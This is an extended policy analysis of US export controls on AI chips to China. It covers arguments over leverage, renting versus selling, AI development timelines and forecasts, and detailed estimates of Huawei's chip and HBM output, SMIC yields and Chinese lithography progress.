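The main weakness of ITIF's revenue argument, when applied to AI chips, is that it leaves out sales to other buyers. While buyers are competing for chips, a sale to China mostly replaces another sale. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* warns that exports could leave American companies with fewer chips for training their own models. Nvidia has also grown so much that its data-centre revenue in the last quarter of 2025 alone, which Futurum puts at $48.4 billion, was about what Huang thought the entire Chinese market was worth in a year. The revenue argument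 is stronger for makers of ordinary chips, and it would be stronger for Nvidia if the AI boom faded.

### Lowering the risk of conflict

Huang told Patel that "victimizing" China and making it an enemy was unlikely to produce a safe world. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk, and both countries to agree on what not to use AI for. That is a good argument for talks but a weak one for selling chips, since the two governments announced their hotline for AI incidents in September 2026 with the chip controls in place.

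Another version of the argument is that China's dependence on chips made by TSMC may lower the risk of a war over Taiwan, a point Jordan Schneider raised on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H20. An invasion could stop TSMC's factories, and China would lose its own supply along with everyone else's. That might help deter Beijing, though probably not much compared with everything else a war would put at stake. The argument also conflicts with using dependence as a threat. Chinese leaders have a reason to protect the supply only if they expect it to continue in peacetime, and they won't expect that if Washington keeps threatening to stop it.

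### Looser controls if superintelligence is far off

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) supports selling H200s even if China does not become dependent on them. The article considers whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, or level off for a long time. Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had asked the same question in January.

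A blockade might give American companies a permanent advantage if superintelligence is a few years away and requires chips that only America can supply. Otherwise, Brookings argues, they would lose the top end of the world's biggest chip market to Huawei. The blockade would also achieve little, because DeepSeek and Alibaba built very capable models under the controls. Brookings therefore preferred Trump's policy of licensing H200s, with limits on quantity and 25% of the price going to the government.

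The article, published in February 2026, wrongly held that AI progress had hit a wall. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and progress sped up further over the summer. By Brookings' reasoning, faster progress makes a blockade more attractive. Anyone who expects even very capable AI to change the world slowly can still make the article's argument.

### When dependence becomes leverage

China depends on American chips. AI Frontiers counts 103 Chinese AI models from a single year and finds that developers trained 100 of them on American hardware. This does not establish whether Washington could use that dependence as leverage.

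Dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier can cut off the supply. Just Security contrasts chips with electricity, where the utility keeps control of the flow and the price. Suppose a Chinese company owns 100,000 Nvidia chips and plans to buy 100,000 more next year. If Washington stops sales, the company keeps the chips it has and loses only the ones it planned to add. The threat is therefore serious when demand is rising fast and the dispute lasts a year or more, but weak in a crisis of a few weeks.

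The policy also requires a buyer that can't prepare, and its supporters have undermined it by describing it so openly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked of getting China "addicted", and Sacks conceded to Hewitt that the Chinese government "sees the same thing that we do" and appeared to be refusing the chips for that reason. Beijing can let in enough chips to fill a shortage and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) counts this power to approve imports selectively as Chinese leverage. A Chinese refusal answers the fear that sales would help China, but it also keeps China from becoming dependent on the chips, so it is not the complete answer to critics of the H200 decision that Hewitt thought it was.

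AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes approving only chips no better than those China can already make in quantity. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese laboratories anything better than they have. But this would give the United States almost no leverage unless Huawei's chips are scarce. China comes to depend on American chips because they are better than Chinese ones or because there aren't enough Chinese ones, and in both cases the sale gives China compute it would otherwise lack.

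ITIF proposes prolonging the dependence by selling China chips but withholding the machines that make them. It praises the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict advanced chipmaking equipment. This is the most coherent form of the engagement position, because the longer China lacks the machines, the longer it needs somebody else's chips. By this logic, someone who wants Nvidia to sell more in China could vote for the MATCH Act.

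Finally, Washington must be willing to carry out a threat to cut off chips. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and relented in July. Earning revenue from China makes the threat less credible, because America would lose that revenue by carrying it out. Beijing could read ITIF's tables of lost research and jobs as reasons an American president would back down. If Nvidia could easily sell the same chips elsewhere, America would lose little revenue by cutting China off, but revenue would then be a weak reason to sell to China.

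### Selling chips and renting them

After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s in return for a share of the revenue, RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that he was giving up leverage. A customer that rents chips never physically has them, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. An American cloud company that owns the chips can close the customer's account within a day. The Chinese company in the example above would then lose access to the 100,000 chips it was already using as well as the 100,000 it wanted. A customer also can't stockpile computing time the way it can stockpile chips. The owner can see how much computing each customer does, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology warns that conditions on H200s are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

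Renting chips to Chinese companies doesn't stop Huawei from improving, so RAND's view that it could preserve the American edge in chips "permanently" is too strong. Customers who know their American supplier can cut them off also have a strong reason to help Huawei improve. A company can train a model on rented American chips, download it and run it on Chinese ones. Cutting off the company's access would then prevent it from training its next model on American chips, but it would keep the model it already has. Renting also fails to deny China the computing power of American chips, which some people want to do, because a rented chip trains a model as well as a bought one.

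Renting out chips from data centres in the United States would also use power that American AI companies want, whereas chips sold to China run on Chinese electricity. Huang told Patel that electricity limits how much computing America can build, while China has fully powered data centres standing empty.

Washington's leverage also depends on who owns the data centre. It can expect an American cloud company to obey an order to cut off a customer, but it has less hold over a small operator in Southeast Asia. Officials could use the November rule to favour American companies by approving their applications and refusing the rest, roughly as Rhodium Group imagines in its scenario of a deal-making Trump. Chinese companies would still get the compute, but Washington could order it cut off.

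## How soon a lead in AI would matter

A lead in AI matters little until AI changes what armies and economies can do. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects that to take ten years or more. He set out his view in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter that responded to Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. If he is right, the next two years will not decide the contest, and the slow-building drawbacks of chip controls deserve more weight than their quick benefits.

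### Ding's case for a contest of decades

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries can use, such as steam power or electricity. It spreads slowly because people have to reorganise their work before they gain much from it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Ding looked at more than ten such technologies for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and found that all of them spread slowly. In separate research on electricity and military power, he found that electrification changed armies gradually, over decades, and that its effects on communications, transport and logistics mattered more than striking new weapons.

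Ding sees early signs of the same thing in AI. Three engineers at OpenAI built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and their job changed from writing code to designing the conditions in which AI agents wrote it. Ding asks how long an entire economy or army would need to make similar adjustments. But the example also supports the opposing view, since the engineers did adjust, and later models may do that cleanup themselves.

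Ding also distrusts predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard the whole time that human-level AI was two years away. In January 2025 Amodei warned that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic chose 2028 for a hypothetical scenario and did not present it as a corrected forecast. Still, anyone who uses a deadline to justify restricting trade should have to explain why the deadline moved.

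Ding's argument about chip controls follows from these long timelines. The controls may push China to make its own high-end chips and to rearrange its supply chains so that Washington can't interfere with them later. These effects would come too late to matter if AI became decisive in 2028. But if that happened in 2040, America would already have used up its leverage and would face a self-sufficient China when AI mattered most.

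A long contest could also favor the controls. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that they will hurt China more with time. He thinks China can match today's largest American training runs by pooling smuggled, older and domestically made chips. But he projects that if current trends continue, a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, and pooling will no longer work. Whether time helps or hurts the controls depends on whether Chinese chip output grows faster than the number of chips a leading model needs, and neither Ding's history of electricity nor Harithas's projection can settle that.

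### How fast armies take up AI

Anthropic claims that an army could field a new AI ability in weeks, based on the war in Ukraine, where armies now develop and test equipment that quickly. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there, and that engineers must fix many problems before armies can use such drones on a large scale. Ukraine is also an unusual case, because an army under attack will accept drones with less testing than a peacetime army would require.

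Amodei argued in 2025 that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Ding thinks the evidence suggests otherwise. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. The American armed forces probably lead the world in getting private technology firms to help them adopt it. In a forthcoming paper in *Security Studies*, Ding finds that China shares technologies, facilities and personnel between military and civilian industry much less efficiently than the United States does.

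This is decent evidence against the idea that China would automatically pull ahead in military AI, but weaker evidence about how fast either army will adopt it. A business can ignore cloud computing for years if it sees no profit in it, whereas an army can order its units to use a new system. And even if a country shares factories and staff efficiently, its generals may still take a decade to change how they fight.

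Cyberattacks are the most likely exception to Ding's timescale. A hacking unit that gets a better model can use it the same day, without new vehicles or supply lines. Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would get early access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, and Ding sees "some validity" in this because China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities to the state. But the rules don't make clear which companies must report or how serious a flaw has to be, and according to one study, it is doubtful that the responsible ministry could handle the volume of reports. Ding is also unconvinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

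The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, uses Ding's work to question the idea of an AI race. It doubts that a lead of six or nine months in computing power would decide a war between the United States and China. It points to Iran, where the United States had faster chips, better intelligence and more precise bombs, yet could neither topple the government nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open. The example is a good warning against equating better technology with victory, but it doesn't show what would happen if one side could disable the other's networks, the kind of lead that worries Anthropic.

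### AI that speeds up its own development

Ding accepts that AI might depart from the historical pattern if it speeds up its own improvement. Unlike electric motors, AI may help design better versions of itself and help redesign the workplaces that use it. But faster research is not the same as faster adoption, and nearly all the new evidence from November 2026 concerns research.

The most important source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

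That figure is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

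To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers must become much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, guesses about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The AI Futures Project's estimate that 1,000 times as many researchers would bring a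 25-fold speed-up implies nearly the same relationship between labour and progress.

Cotra notes that if this feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling from extra labour refutes the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent any speed-up, but the shortage could still hold research back later. That possibility matters a great deal for chip policy because American controls try to create such a shortage in China.

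METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks and is up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that rate, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028.

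Statisticians have found faults in the measure, but most of these faults don't move that date far. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes the early growth less impressive than it looked, though models passed the easy stretch some time ago. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date by only about four months.

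A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google have measured in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the gap stayed that size, horizons on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, so it may take much longer.

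Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Given all this, Ding's argument about slipping dates looks weaker than it did in May, but his argument about adoption largely holds. Naam's figures even support it. If AI does much less in the daily work of OpenAI and Google than its benchmark scores suggest, a ministry or an infantry brigade will probably get no more out of it.

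### What forecasters expect

Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Huang on chip sales, was fairly sceptical of short AI timelines until the autumn of 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by that autumn one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics where models excel, because companies want training methods that work and can test them by running them, even without a theory of why they work.

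Critics answered that much of the difficulty is in first deciding what to measure. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He also concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. For example, a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't yet edit his videos. His forecast depends on narrow skill at AI research leading to better models in general, as it has before.

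Most of the forecasts below come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The forecast by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and assumes that nobody slows development down. Thomas Kwa of METR published his forecast in February, before the summer's acceleration.

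| Forecaster (2026) | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo, November | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
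| Patel, November | AI as good as the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kwa, February | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The forecasts vary partly because they are about different events. An AI that can do all of AI research might not be able to do everyone else's job. Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree about one event, and they have identified the reason. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to keep finding better methods with a fixed stock of chips, so that progress accelerates through many rounds of improvement. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this. If Erdil is right, progress will continue to need new chips, which take years to make, and a country short of them will stay behind for longer.

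Forecasters also sometimes expect too little. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was well above that. But most of the people in the table belong to a fairly small circle that has thought about superintelligence for years, and historians of technology like Ding would give later dates.

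### How chip policy turns on the answer

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sullivan and Feldman published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, offers a way to connect these forecasts to policy. They ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for slower and more uneven progress, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

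The case for denying China frontier AI is strongest if superintelligence is coming, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", as Brookings quotes them. The case is weaker if any of these conditions doesn't hold. If copying is easy, a lead lasts only as long as China takes to copy, however few chips it has for research. If China cares more about putting AI to work than about building the best model, denying it the frontier achieves less and might persuade it to start racing. If superintelligence is far off, Ding's concerns about adoption and self-sufficiency matter more.

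Their scheme is useful because it shows that two people can agree on every fact about Chinese chips and still disagree about whether to sell American chips to China. It is less useful to an official who doesn't know when superhuman AI will arrive. Even Erdil, the sceptic in that debate, puts the chance of superhuman AI before 2029 at one in five. An official who believed him would have to prepare for that, and also for the four-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive by then and the long-run harms of the controls keep adding up.

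RAND recommends responding to this uncertainty by spending money now to keep options open, according to the summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). That includes developing ways to find out who has how much computing power, and building the technology to verify an agreement. The advice is sensible, but few choices in chip policy can be undone. Nvidia can't recall a chip it has sold to China, and if a ban leads China to build a factory, lifting the ban won't remove it.

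### How many years the leverage must last

If AI becomes good enough to decide the contest at the end of 2028, 2030 or 2040, denial must work for two, four or fourteen years from the end of 2026. This assumes a country can use the new AI almost at once. If the goal is to keep China behind until armies and industries have absorbed the AI, denial must work for that additional time too. The five- and ten-year figures here are only illustrations.

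| AI good enough at the end of | Adoption in weeks | Adoption in 5 years | Adoption in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| 2030 | 4 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 2040 | 14 years | 19 years | 24 years |

Slow adoption also makes a given lead less valuable. Suppose America reaches the decisive level at the end of 2028 and China a year later, the shorter of the leads Anthropic hopes for. If adoption takes weeks, America has nearly a year in which it can do things that China can't. If adoption takes both countries ten years at a steady pace, then by the end of 2033 America will be half finished and China two-fifths finished, which gives America an advantage but hardly a decisive one.

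If China adopts AI at half the American speed, as Ding's cloud figures might suggest, it would be one-fifth finished by the end of 2033. Without any American head start it would have been one-quarter finished, so the controls would account for much less of its lag than its own slow adoption. If China instead adopts AI twice as fast as America, it would be four-fifths finished by then and well ahead, despite starting a year late. When adoption is slow, relative speed therefore matters far more than a year's head start, which gives Washington reason to care about its own armed forces' use of AI at least as much as about who buys Nvidia's chips.

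The date also affects which controls are worth having. The AI Overwatch Act's 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would cover three-quarters of the time to the end of 2028, but only about a tenth of the time to the end of 2040. If the date is 2028, Washington would gain most from stopping the smuggling, rental and sale of finished chips, and a new ban on chipmaking machines would come too late to do much. If it is 2040, controls on machines would matter more, because lithography machines would still help determine what chips China could make. A Chinese company that bought H200s in 2027 would have replaced them long before then, and the sale would matter mainly through its effect on Huawei.

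Countries that want a treaty to restrain AI before the end of 2028 need to sign it and have some way to check compliance within two years. Negotiators who had until 2040 could take longer, but they would need a threat that Beijing still feared in the 2030s.

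## How long China's chip output will stay far behind

Denying China AI chips cannot work for two years, let alone fourteen, if Chinese factories can soon make enough of their own. The most detailed public forecast of their output is a 2026 study of Huawei's chip roadmap by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch uses Huawei as a stand-in for China because Huawei has the largest market share in China of any Chinese chip designer. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and doesn't expect it to catch up by 2030.

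### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI measures chip output in H100-equivalents, multiplying the number of each kind of chip by its speed relative to an Nvidia H100 and adding up the results. A simple count of chips would overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because an Nvidia chip does several times as much work. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as half an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no hardware for the same 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch uses its 16-bit speed, which is about three-quarters of the H100's.

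Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It based this estimate on how many chips Huawei could equip with memory, because memory is scarcer than processors. The last column of this table is Epoch's figures multiplied by the speeds above.

| Chip | Memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
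| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The column adds up to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's own total of 880,000. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents. That is four times as many chips as Huawei will make, and each is almost seven times as fast, so Huawei's output in computing power is 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. Huang was exaggerating only a little when he told Patel in April that Huawei was shipping "millions" of chips, but Huawei's chips are so much slower than Nvidia's that the count makes the gap look smaller than it is.

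### Memory is the limit now, and chip speed will be later

About a third of the Ascends in the table need foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch also estimates the output Huawei could sustain using only Chinese-made HBM. It splits Nvidia's advantage into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the amount of computing power each attaches to a gigabyte of it.

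| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| Total compute (the two multiplied) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028, when Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

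The gap in memory narrows because ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of memory chips, is expanding. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis expects its HBM production to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. The gap in compute per gigabyte grows because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's and Nvidia may put less memory on its Rubin Ultra chip to save HBM. After 2028, more Chinese memory would therefore help Huawei less than it would today.

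The 1% figure is uncertain. Epoch assumes that a Rubin Ultra has 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If Nvidia used 512 gigabytes, it could make only half as many chips from the same HBM, and its advantage in 2028 would be about 50 times. Epoch also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend, and it treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures as rates that CXMT reaches only in December. These two assumptions are reasonable, but together they cut its estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, because production is rising so steeply that a few months make a large difference.

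The 1% also leaves out chips without HBM, such as the Ascend 950PR, which accounts for over two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no plan to keep making such chips, though Epoch points out that a bad enough memory shortage could lead it to do so. A share of 1 to 3% in 2028 seems a more reasonable estimate than exactly 1%. Smuggled memory could raise the share further, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, its share would reach only 11%.

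Comparing countries instead of companies would show China further behind. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets about two-thirds of Chinese HBM in 2028 and that Nvidia gets 44% of the world's. Much of what Nvidia doesn't get goes to other American designers, such as Google and AMD.

Epoch offers only a rough calculation for 2030, with deliberately generous assumptions. It assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, an enormous increase in two years but still less than Nvidia makes in 2026.

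### Whether China makes HBM in volume yet

The 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM would need almost a million HBM stacks. Yet *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume.

Most of the evidence supports Downing. In August 2026 CXMT began "risk production" of HBM3E, the kind of memory in Nvidia's H200, which means it is running its line before the process is ready and accepting that much of the output will be scrap. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, forecasts mass production from the end of 2026. It also says the memory performs more like the older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production will start in 2027. In October CXMT was still sending engineering samples to two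 Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026).

CXMT's main difficulty is yield, the share of its output that works. About 30% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) survives wafer production, and about 70% of that survives stacking and packaging, so about 21% is usable. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives a consistent range of 20 to 30% for the whole process. EconoTimes puts SK Hynix's yield at roughly 70%. If CXMT matched that, it would get more than three times as much HBM from the same wafers.

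Huawei ships its own brand of HBM without saying who makes it, and some of it could come from CXMT or from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. Epoch AI calculated its figure of 240,000 from forecasts of factory capacity, not from deliveries. So as of early December 2026, Chinese companies make HBM, but there is no good evidence that any of them makes it in volume.

If none of those 240,000 chips appeared, Huawei's output in 2026 would drop only from 3.8% to about 3.3% of Nvidia's. But if CXMT's expansion ran a year behind SemiAnalysis's schedule, CXMT would have about half as many HBM wafers for 2028's chips, and Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would be at least halved.

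### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can calculate if data always arrives on time. That is a good guide to how well the chip can train a model or process a long question. To generate an answer, though, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more. Huawei designed the two versions of its Ascend 950 around this difference. The 950PR, which has slower memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, is for processing the question, and the 950DT, which has HBM that moves 4 terabytes a second, is for generating the answer.

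Huawei is less far behind in memory speed than in calculating speed. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, the total memory speed of the chips it produces will be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times the percentages for calculating speed. At a guessed price of $20,000, Huawei's 950DT also provides as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, but less than a third as much calculating speed per dollar. China's chip shortage should therefore hurt the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

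Poor software limits the performance of Huawei's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a test in which DeepSeek got about 60% of an Nvidia H100's performance from Huawei's Ascend 910C, although the chip's specifications implied 76%. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. If Chinese laboratories have to use Ascends anyway, they will find and fix many of the software's faults, so the gap may shrink.

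Huawei also tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, any of which can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but distant chips in it share connections that can become congested. It should do well on work that engineers can divide so that most data moves between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well it does on other work.

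### Why SMIC is stuck near 5 to 7 nanometres

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines. Its DUV machines can print a 28-nanometre chip with one exposure per layer, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). (These lengths are names for chip generations and no longer describe any particular part.) For a 7-nanometre chip, SMIC has to expose some layers several times, a technique called multi-patterning. It could go beyond 5 nanometres this way, but each generation needs more exposures, so Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade.

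If each extra exposure ruined 1% of the chips, thirty extra exposures would ruin about a quarter of them. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres was below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Large chips have the lowest yields, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land on the wafer at random, the yield, or share of good chips, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 35% of 400-square-millimetre chips would work, as would 18% of 665-square-millimetre chips and 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips. Actual losses are smaller, because a designer can switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

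The formula helps explain why Huawei's 2026 chip is slower than its 2025 one. The 910C combines two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which TSMC made before it discovered who the customer was. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the pieces to about 400 square millimetres, accepting a slower chip so that more of them would work.

SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that two-to-one advantage through 2030. Even so, Huawei plans to make its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so Huawei must get the remaining factor of 3.3 mainly by using larger pieces of silicon or putting more of them in each package. Both approaches make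 failures more common or more expensive.

Even if the plan works, the Ascend 970 will only come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei would still be about four years behind, as it is now. Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly that the gap in speed grows even if the lag stays at four years. Nvidia's best chip had about seven times the rated speed of Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch expects it to have 17.5 times the rated speed in 2027.

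### When China might have its own lithography machines

China has started making immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its best chips. Shanghai Aishengna delivered the first five in July 2026 for chipmakers to test, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com lists the first customers as SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. A month before the delivery, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would make such machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The delivery makes that forecast look too late, though five machines do not refute it.

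Planned output is also five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Huawei is paying other lithography companies to develop machines, and the most important machine uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. A company can build a few machines with lenses from a secret source, but probably not a hundred a year.

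Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. China has a prototype, but it had not made a chip by August 2026, according to James. In October, Huawei's consumer business head, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing the technology (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). Later that month, Jo covered Chinese claims of a breakthrough but judged that ASML was still well ahead (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

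ASML's history suggests that a prototype is an early step. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV for mass production only around 2019. China should need less than thirteen years, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have worked on it. But it has to build its own light source and find Chinese suppliers for the mirrors and lasers that ASML buys from other companies. Mass production with Chinese EUV machines in the early 2030s would be fast, and the mid-2030s seems more likely.

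### Stacking circuits from 2030

Huawei plans to make denser chips without EUV by printing two layers of circuits with SMIC's existing process and bonding one on top of the other. The copper connections between them would be dense enough for the pair to work as a single chip. Huawei calls this LogicFolding and introduced it in a 2026 phone chip, which has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million the year before. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. By 2031 Huawei wants to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre, which it compares to a 1.4-nanometre process. Two full layers would give about 310 million, so that goal requires either a third layer or denser circuits.

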